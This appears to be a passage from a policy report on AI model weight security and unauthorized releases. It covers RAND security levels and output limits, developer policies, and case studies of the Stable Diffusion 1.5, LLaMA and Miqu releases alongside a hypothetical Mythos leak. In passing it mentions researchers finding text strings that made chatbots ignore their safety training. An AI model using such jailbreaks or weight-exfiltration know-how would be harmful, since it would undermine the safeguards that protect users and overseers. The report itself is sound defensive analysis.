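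The developer should base its limit on the size of the smallest useful copy of the model, not the size of the stored file. RAND recommends assuming that a thief would take only 4 bits of each weight, then adding a wide safety margin because part of a mixture-of-experts model might be dangerous by itself. It suggests treating a model as no more than a tenth of its actual size. A 140-gigabyte model then counts as 14 gigabytes, and a limit of 1% per year allows only about 16 kilobytes per hour, or fewer than 3,000 words of English.

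One researcher could work within that limit, but a company with thousands of employees couldn't. RAND also gives a looser example of 5% per year, which it applies to every connection at a higher level of security. Even that would give the whole company only about 13,000 words per hour. A model ten times as large would allow ten times as much text. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether output limits were worthwhile. Based on these figures, that seems to depend on the size of the model and the number of users. RAND acknowledges that the method may become impractical if much smaller models become dangerous.

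A limit on outgoing data also has to be somewhere the partner can't remove it. RAND recommends building it into the hardware, for example with cables that can carry only a little data. A customer that owns the building could replace the cable or carry out a disk, so the limit there has to be inside the sealed machine or work alongside encryption. Developers can enforce limits more easily on their own systems. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists limits on outgoing data among the company's defenses for its weights, along with a rule that two people must approve access.

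### What security standards require of partners

RAND defines five levels of security, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the highest-priority operations of the most capable governments. A developer that lends out a model should aim for at least SL3, the first level meant to stop insiders such as disgruntled employees, because a partner's employee who can log in to the server that holds the model poses much the same threat.

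At SL3, no outside service may have access to the weights. Any supplier whose staff or systems could reach them must be as secure as the developer. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy, and RAND suggests that no more than 20 people be able to make one. A developer can still rent machines from a cloud company if no other organization uses them. Lending a customer the weights as a plain file would break these rules unless the developer treated the customer's staff and servers as part of its own security system.

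SL4 prohibits outsiders from ever having access to the weights or to the protected equipment that holds them. RAND also calls for confidential computing with protection against physical attacks, and for a key that the protected hardware generates and never releases. It doubts that a standard cloud service could meet this level, though a specially built one might. Nobody could reach SL5 when RAND published its study. RAND's levels are benchmarks, so partners don't have to follow them unless a contract or law requires it.

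Some developers refer to RAND's levels in their own safety policies. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set a security standard called ASL-3 for its more capable models. Anthropic had to document how these models would meet the standard even on a partner's systems, where safeguards might differ. But that month Anthropic also narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. An enthusiastic employee with a copied file would probably not count as sophisticated, but an engineer capable of an attack like TEE.fail might.

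In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The policy's table of planned measures has no separate rule for partners that hold weights. Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. Developers who followed RAND's SL4 strictly could not share such a model with anyone as a plain file, and might need special arrangements even with their cloud hosts. But Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations on its own.

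METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Cohere. The policies commonly include protections for model weights, and Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels as a guide. These policies are developers' promises about their own conduct and can't bind customers, so a developer has to put any security rules for its partners in the contract.

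California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, including how they prevent people inside or outside the company from transferring unreleased weights without permission. The framework Anthropic published to comply covers the protection of its weights. The law makes it easier to see whether a developer has a plan for partners, but it doesn't set a minimum level of security.

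### Lending an older or weaker model

A developer can also limit the damage from a leak by lending the customer an old model. Miqu, for example, was already out of date when it leaked. Lending an old model doesn't make a leak less likely, and it might make one more likely if the customer's employees conclude that the model isn't worth guarding.

Customers have no reason to sign a contract and pay for a restricted old model if they can download an equally good one for free. Any old model they will pay for is therefore still worth something to a leaker. Someone who has an old model's weights might also work out its design from their structure, as RAND points out, and the developer may still use much of that design in its newest models.

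Quantizing a model before giving it to a partner hardly reduces the potential loss from a leak. A small model trained for one job is a better choice. If a bank needs to sort customers' complaints, the developer can supply a model that does little else, which few people would bother to leak.

Some partners can't use an older or weaker model as a substitute. An outside evaluator has to test the model the developer plans to release, since an older one may behave differently. The companies in Project Glasswing wanted Mythos because it could find flaws that weaker models missed. In both cases the developer can offer hosted access to the real model. A customer with several kinds of work might run a small model on its own machines for confidential records and use the newest hosted model for everything else.

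### Why some customers insist on the file

Customers who want a copy of a model's weights for privacy may soon have an alternative. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts with about 70% confidence that by mid-2027 OpenAI and Anthropic will both offer hosted services that hide users' requests even from the companies. The same protected memory would hold both the requests and the weights, so a thief would have to defeat the same defenses to steal either. If the prediction is right, a hospital whose regulator accepted the arrangement could use a hosted model without showing its records to the developer.

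Other customers want a file because they don't want to depend on the developer. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its customers could do nothing. A sealed machine may not solve this problem, because if it needs a new key every month, the developer can switch it off by refusing to send one. The developer may see that as a safeguard against a careless partner, but the customer worries that a dispute over politics or a bill could stop its business.

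A sealed system can also cost the customer more, because it has to buy or rent approved hardware and may not be able to use servers it already owns. Its engineers can't look inside the protected area, so it has to wait for the developer to fix problems there. With a plain model file, the customer can choose cheaper machines, quantize the model to fit them, and modify the model whenever it likes. A company that processes millions of documents a day might save enough money this way to insist on getting the file.

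The developer can meet some of these demands without giving up the weights. It could promise to keep a version running for a fixed number of years, or issue keys that last long enough for the customer to switch to another supplier. It could also leave a key with an independent company, which would release it to the customer's sealed machine if the developer went bankrupt or withdrew the model without a reason allowed by the contract. The customer could then keep using the model without having a file that its employees could upload. Software companies have long made similar arrangements for their source code.

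## What did the releases change, and were they justified?

In the summer of 2024, Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the most popular image generator on Hugging Face and the model that offenders most often used to make sexual images of children. Runway did not cause all of this by publishing version 1.5, because version 1.4 was already public and could do most of the same things. A release's effect is the difference between what happened and what would probably have happened without it. For the models that got out between 2022 and 2024, that difference was usually small, since the public already had something similar or got it within a few months. This is a reasonable defence of Runway, but it would not excuse leaking a restricted model with strong hacking abilities, because software companies may need those months to repair their products.

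### How people used Stable Diffusion 1.5

IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024) reports that people were downloading version 1.5 from Hugging Face over 6 million times a month in August 2024. Some programs download the file again on every new machine, so this is not a count of users. An undated list on Hugging Face, *Image Generation*, shows about 1.5 million downloads for one copy of version 1.5 and 396,000 for version 1.4. Most people who could choose between the two evidently preferred version 1.5.

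Programmers built many tools and models on version 1.5. ControlNet lets users set the pose or outline of a picture, and many of its models work only with version 1.5. Hugging Face lists 1,098 fine-tuned models under one copy of the file Runway published. The Decoder credits Stable Diffusion with letting small teams and solo developers build and adapt their own models, but they could already do this with the versions CompVis released in August 2022. If Runway had not released version 1.5, these developers would probably have built on version 1.4 and got slightly worse pictures.

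Users were less keen on version 2.0. Stability had removed explicit pictures from the training data. Meyer (2022) reported in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* that the new version was also worse at drawing celebrities and imitating particular artists. Emad Mostaque told users that Stability had to block either images of children or pornography, because a model that could generate both was likely to lead to disaster. Some users called this censorship and stayed with version 1.5.

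### Sexual images of children

Mostaque was right about the danger. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), from the Stanford Internet Observatory, checked LAION-5B, the dataset from which Stable Diffusion's training images came, against digital signatures of known child sexual abuse material and found many hundreds of matches. LAION withdrew the dataset at once and eight months later published a version with more than 2,000 links to suspected abuse images removed.

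*Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials* (2024), by the child-safety non-profit Thorn, reports that version 1.5 was still the most popular base model among these offenders in late 2024. Thorn says the model is so risky because its training data included abuse images, and because it learned from both adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children and can combine the two.

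In the online communities Thorn sampled, realistic AI images made up only about 1% of abuse files, and that share stayed roughly the same from June 2023. But the proportion of AI images that looked like photographs rose from about 66% to 82.8%, which makes it harder for investigators to tell which pictures show a real child who needs help. Some offenders also use the models to make new images of children whose abuse other people have already photographed.

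Most of this would probably have happened without version 1.5. CompVis's earlier versions were also trained on LAION's images, so they had both weaknesses Thorn describes. People had also switched off version 1.4's filter almost immediately. Offenders mostly use models that hobbyists have trained further on pornography, and the hobbyists could have started from version 1.4. Thorn thinks even a version 1.5 trained on clean data would have made only a limited difference unless the hobbyists had been equally careful.

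Still, users preferred version 1.5 because it made better images, and that also makes it better for producing abuse images. Nobody seems to have measured how much worse version 1.4 is for this purpose. Whatever the difference, the August 2022 release, which Stability backed, mattered more because it first gave the public an unfiltered model.

In 2022, Stability told Hugging Face that the version 1.5 file Runway had released was Stability's own leaked property. Two years later, a Stability spokesperson emphasized to IEEE Spectrum that the company "did not release or maintain" that version.

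### Runway takes its copy down

Thiel's report recommended that platforms stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that had no added safety measures "where feasible", according to a quotation in Courthouse News in December 2023. Hugging Face kept hosting the model. In August 2024, the AI policy researcher David Evan Harris asked Runway why people could still download it. Days later, on 29 August, Runway removed its page.

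Runway called this a "planned deprecation of research models and code", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The timing suggests that Harris's questions at least sped up the plan. Runway's statement did not mention child abuse, and the company was by then concentrating on newer video models, so it may also have wanted to stop maintaining an old one.

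Comfy-Org, which develops image-generation software, put an identical copy on Hugging Face the same day so people could keep testing older programs. Civitai, another site for sharing models, kept version 1.5 and hundreds of models derived from it. It told Harris and his IEEE Spectrum co-author that it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Thorn found no sign that GitHub had acted either. Runway could not repair the copies other people had saved, though LAION could repair its collection and publish it again.

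### What followed from the other cases

Researchers quickly built on LLaMA, though many of them could have got it directly from Meta. On 13 March 2023, 11 days after the torrent appeared, a Stanford group released Alpaca. They had trained the smallest LLaMA model to follow instructions for less than $600, using 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. That July, a team led from Carnegie Mellon University used Vicuna, another descendant of LLaMA, to find strings of text that made chatbots ignore their safety training. Some also worked on closed models like ChatGPT. Both teams included university researchers of the kind Meta was approving, so neither result clearly depended on the leak.

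The leak made more difference to hobbyists. Eight days after the torrent appeared, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, which runs quantized models on an ordinary laptop and is still a standard tool. Many of its first users probably had leaked copies. Without the leak, they would soon have had a legal alternative, because a research institute in Abu Dhabi published Falcon 40B, a model of broadly similar strength, in May.

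Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. The company cited researchers' demand for the first Llama model and does not seem to have said that the leak changed its mind. A year later, Mark Zuckerberg defended open release partly by arguing that foreign spies could easily steal closed models, which fit on a thumb drive. The leak may have influenced Meta by showing how much outsiders would do with its model for free, but only people inside the company would know whether it did.

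Hobbyists also fine-tuned Miqu into Senku, combined it with another model to make Miquliz, and made several versions of Midnight Miqu, which became popular for writing fiction. Businesses had good reason to avoid these models because Mistral had never licensed the original. The release did not visibly hurt Mistral. Within a month, the company had launched a stronger model, Mistral Large, and a partnership with Microsoft. It raised €600 million in June 2024. It may still have lost some paying customers for Mistral Medium.

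The access leaks changed even less. OpenAI launched Sora for paying customers on 9 December 2024, 13 days after the artists' protest, and does not seem to have announced any payment for testers. Nobody has publicly linked an attack to the Discord group that used Mythos.

The table compares the three weight releases with an imaginary one, in which somebody uploaded Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it.

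| Model | Similar model that anyone could download | How much sooner the public got this ability |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Version 1.4, two months earlier | Not at all, apart from better pictures |
| LLaMA | Falcon 40B, May 2023 | About three months |
| Miqu | Alibaba's Qwen1.5 72B, February 2024 | About a week |
| Mythos Preview (imaginary leak) | Z.ai's GLM-5.3, late summer 2026 | Four to five months |

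### Why people released the models

Only some of the people responsible have explained themselves. In the discussion that julien-c opened on Hugging Face, Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, wrote that the company wanted "to empower anyone to create the impossible". Runway also sold AI tools to artists and film-makers, so it stood to gain from having its name on a famous model. The Sora artists were protesting against unpaid work and what they saw as a publicity exercise. The only explanation for the Miqu leak comes from Arthur Mensch, whose company's model was leaked and who called the other company's employee "over-enthusiastic". The person who leaked LLaMA has never given a serious explanation in public.

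### The argument for releasing a model without permission

Runway's supporters, and people who favour open models more generally, have offered four reasons that together make a case for releases like that of version 1.5:

1. Several groups made the model, so one of them should not be able to keep it from everybody.
2. The public had been promised it.
3. Outsiders can examine a model properly only if they have the file.
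4. A very similar model was already public, so this one would do little extra harm.

Runway can defend its release as the product of shared work, since its researcher helped invent the method. A commenter on Hugging Face said everyone involved was "building on top of each other". But shared work supports a joint decision at least as well as a decision by one partner, because everyone who contributed has a claim to be consulted. Runway can argue more convincingly that the owners named in the earlier versions' licence had already consented to derivatives. Neither argument applies to the customer's employee who leaked Miqu, or to a research applicant who had only been given access to LLaMA.

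Stability had led people to expect version 1.5 soon, and one user thanked Runway for keeping the company to its word. But a promise to release something soon usually means when it is ready, and Stability said it had more safety work to do. Its critics could reply that it had named no date and had not yet formed its committee on releases. Still, Stability released version 2.0 with filtered training data only five weeks after version 1.5 came out, so some safety work was under way, and users who waited for it would not have waited long. In any case, Runway had no duty to keep Stability's promise. Meta and Mistral had made no such promise to the public.

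Independent scrutiny has been valuable, as the Carnegie Mellon team's work on chatbots shows. For version 1.5, however, the most important discovery came from the training data, which LAION had published separately. Thiel could have found the abuse images in LAION-5B even if Runway had never released the model. His report came 14 months after the release, too late to withdraw the file from everyone who had it. By contrast, researchers who find a fault in a hosted model can ask the developer to fix it for all users at once.

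The claim that version 1.5 added little risk is the best of the four reasons, and the evidence above mostly supports it. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew made the main counter-argument in 2022, about the first public release of Stable Diffusion, in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*. They accepted that AI tools for making offensive images were probably inevitable, but "not this soon". A delay gives lawmakers and safety researchers time to catch up, even if somebody else eventually builds the same tool. They also thought that image generators offered little social benefit beyond entertainment, which many artists and designers would dispute. Their argument for delay is strong when people use the time well. It is weaker for version 1.5, because laws and filters introduced that autumn would not have affected copies of version 1.4.

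Unauthorized releases might also make developers less willing to share their next models, but any such effect has been uneven. OpenAI cut off every artist testing Sora, and Stability kept Stable Diffusion 1.6 on its own servers. But Stability continued to publish the weights of other models, Meta became much more open after its leak, and Mistral still supplies weights to customers under strict terms.

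These points give Runway a respectable case, though the case would have been stronger if Runway had announced a date and given Stability a few weeks to object. The people who leaked Miqu and LLaMA had no claim to the work and no promise to rely on. Their leaks did little lasting damage, but they couldn't have known that when they posted the files.

### Would the argument work for a model like Mythos?

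A vendor's contractor did not help create Mythos, and Anthropic had not promised to release it publicly. Outside evaluators can examine such a model through hosted access, although the developer decides who gets access. The argument for leaking the weights would therefore depend almost entirely on the claim that attackers would soon have a similar model anyway.

They did get something similar fairly soon. Britain's AI Security Institute, AISI, found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, was 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, placed GLM-5.2 level with an Anthropic model from February, but well below the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.3 followed in August. It scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 or OpenAI's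 GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, with 84.5%, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It came just behind them on a test of exploiting vulnerabilities.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his claim from a few weeks earlier that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He had expected more cyberattacks, but thought the leak would have sped up an existing trend instead of creating a new kind of danger. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached the same level and had been downloadable for over a month without a catastrophe.

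A rush of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software followed, in what some people call "Black October". At the end of the month, Lambert still held most of his view, but he was nervous about it and no longer thought "fine" was the right word. He described an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. A criminal would still have had to get people to visit the site, so finding the flaw was only one step in an attack.

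Even if Lambert is right about GLM-5.3, the same ability might have done more harm in April. By the time anyone could download GLM-5.3, defenders had been using Mythos for months. Anthropic had given the companies in Project Glasswing $100 million in credits to search their own systems and important open-source software for flaws, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. We can't tell how many attacks this prevented, but a leak in April would have let attackers start looking for the same flaws on the same day as defenders.

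Although Z.ai publishes its models, it also thought a delay was worthwhile. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported that the company held back GLM-5.3's weights for safety testing. At first, Z.ai let only selected security partners use the model.

Some security experts think restrictions do more harm than good. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argued that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their own software before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organization, so defenders have more to gain from better tools. In June, iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* reported that security leaders similarly complained that limits on access put defenders at a disadvantage.

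These are good arguments for giving many more defenders access to a hosted model, where the developer can watch for abuse. They are much weaker as arguments for a leak. Saxe wants closed models to be widely available partly because developers can monitor them, and expects attackers to avoid such models for the same reason. In another essay, Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, warned that downloadable models let attackers look for unknown flaws "in the shadows". Whoever uploaded Mythos would have given them a better model to do it with. (Saxe also wants American companies to publish more open models, to avoid leaving that market to others.)

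Openness can also be defended on political grounds. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute told MIT Technology Review that the clearest reason for open models is to prevent a mass concentration of power. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls for scrutiny of access restrictions because governments could use them as leverage over companies. That worry is more than theoretical, given the US order of June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But a leak is a strange remedy for concentrated power, since it lets one unelected person make an irreversible decision for everyone.

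Someone who releases a model without permission is likely to be wrong about whether it is safe to publish. Suppose 100 people could copy a model and 99 of them think publishing it would be dangerous. If the hundredth disagrees and publishes it, the model still gets out, so the most optimistic judgment decides the outcome even if it is mistaken. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A person who sees that nobody else with access has published the model should take that as a reason to doubt their own judgment.

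The case for waiting weakens with time. Tom Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, wrote in June that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) no longer believed anyone could keep strong hacking abilities from malicious users. Once a model as good as Mythos Preview is freely available, a leak of Mythos Preview adds little, just as version 1.5 added little to version 1.4. This does not apply to Anthropic's newer, stronger models, and the people most likely to have access to a restricted model usually work with the newest one.

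Someone who believes a developer is hiding a serious danger has better options than publishing the weights. They can take test results or internal documents to a regulator, legislator or journalist, who can investigate without giving the model to criminals. For example, Anthropic investigated after the Discord group's source went to Bloomberg.
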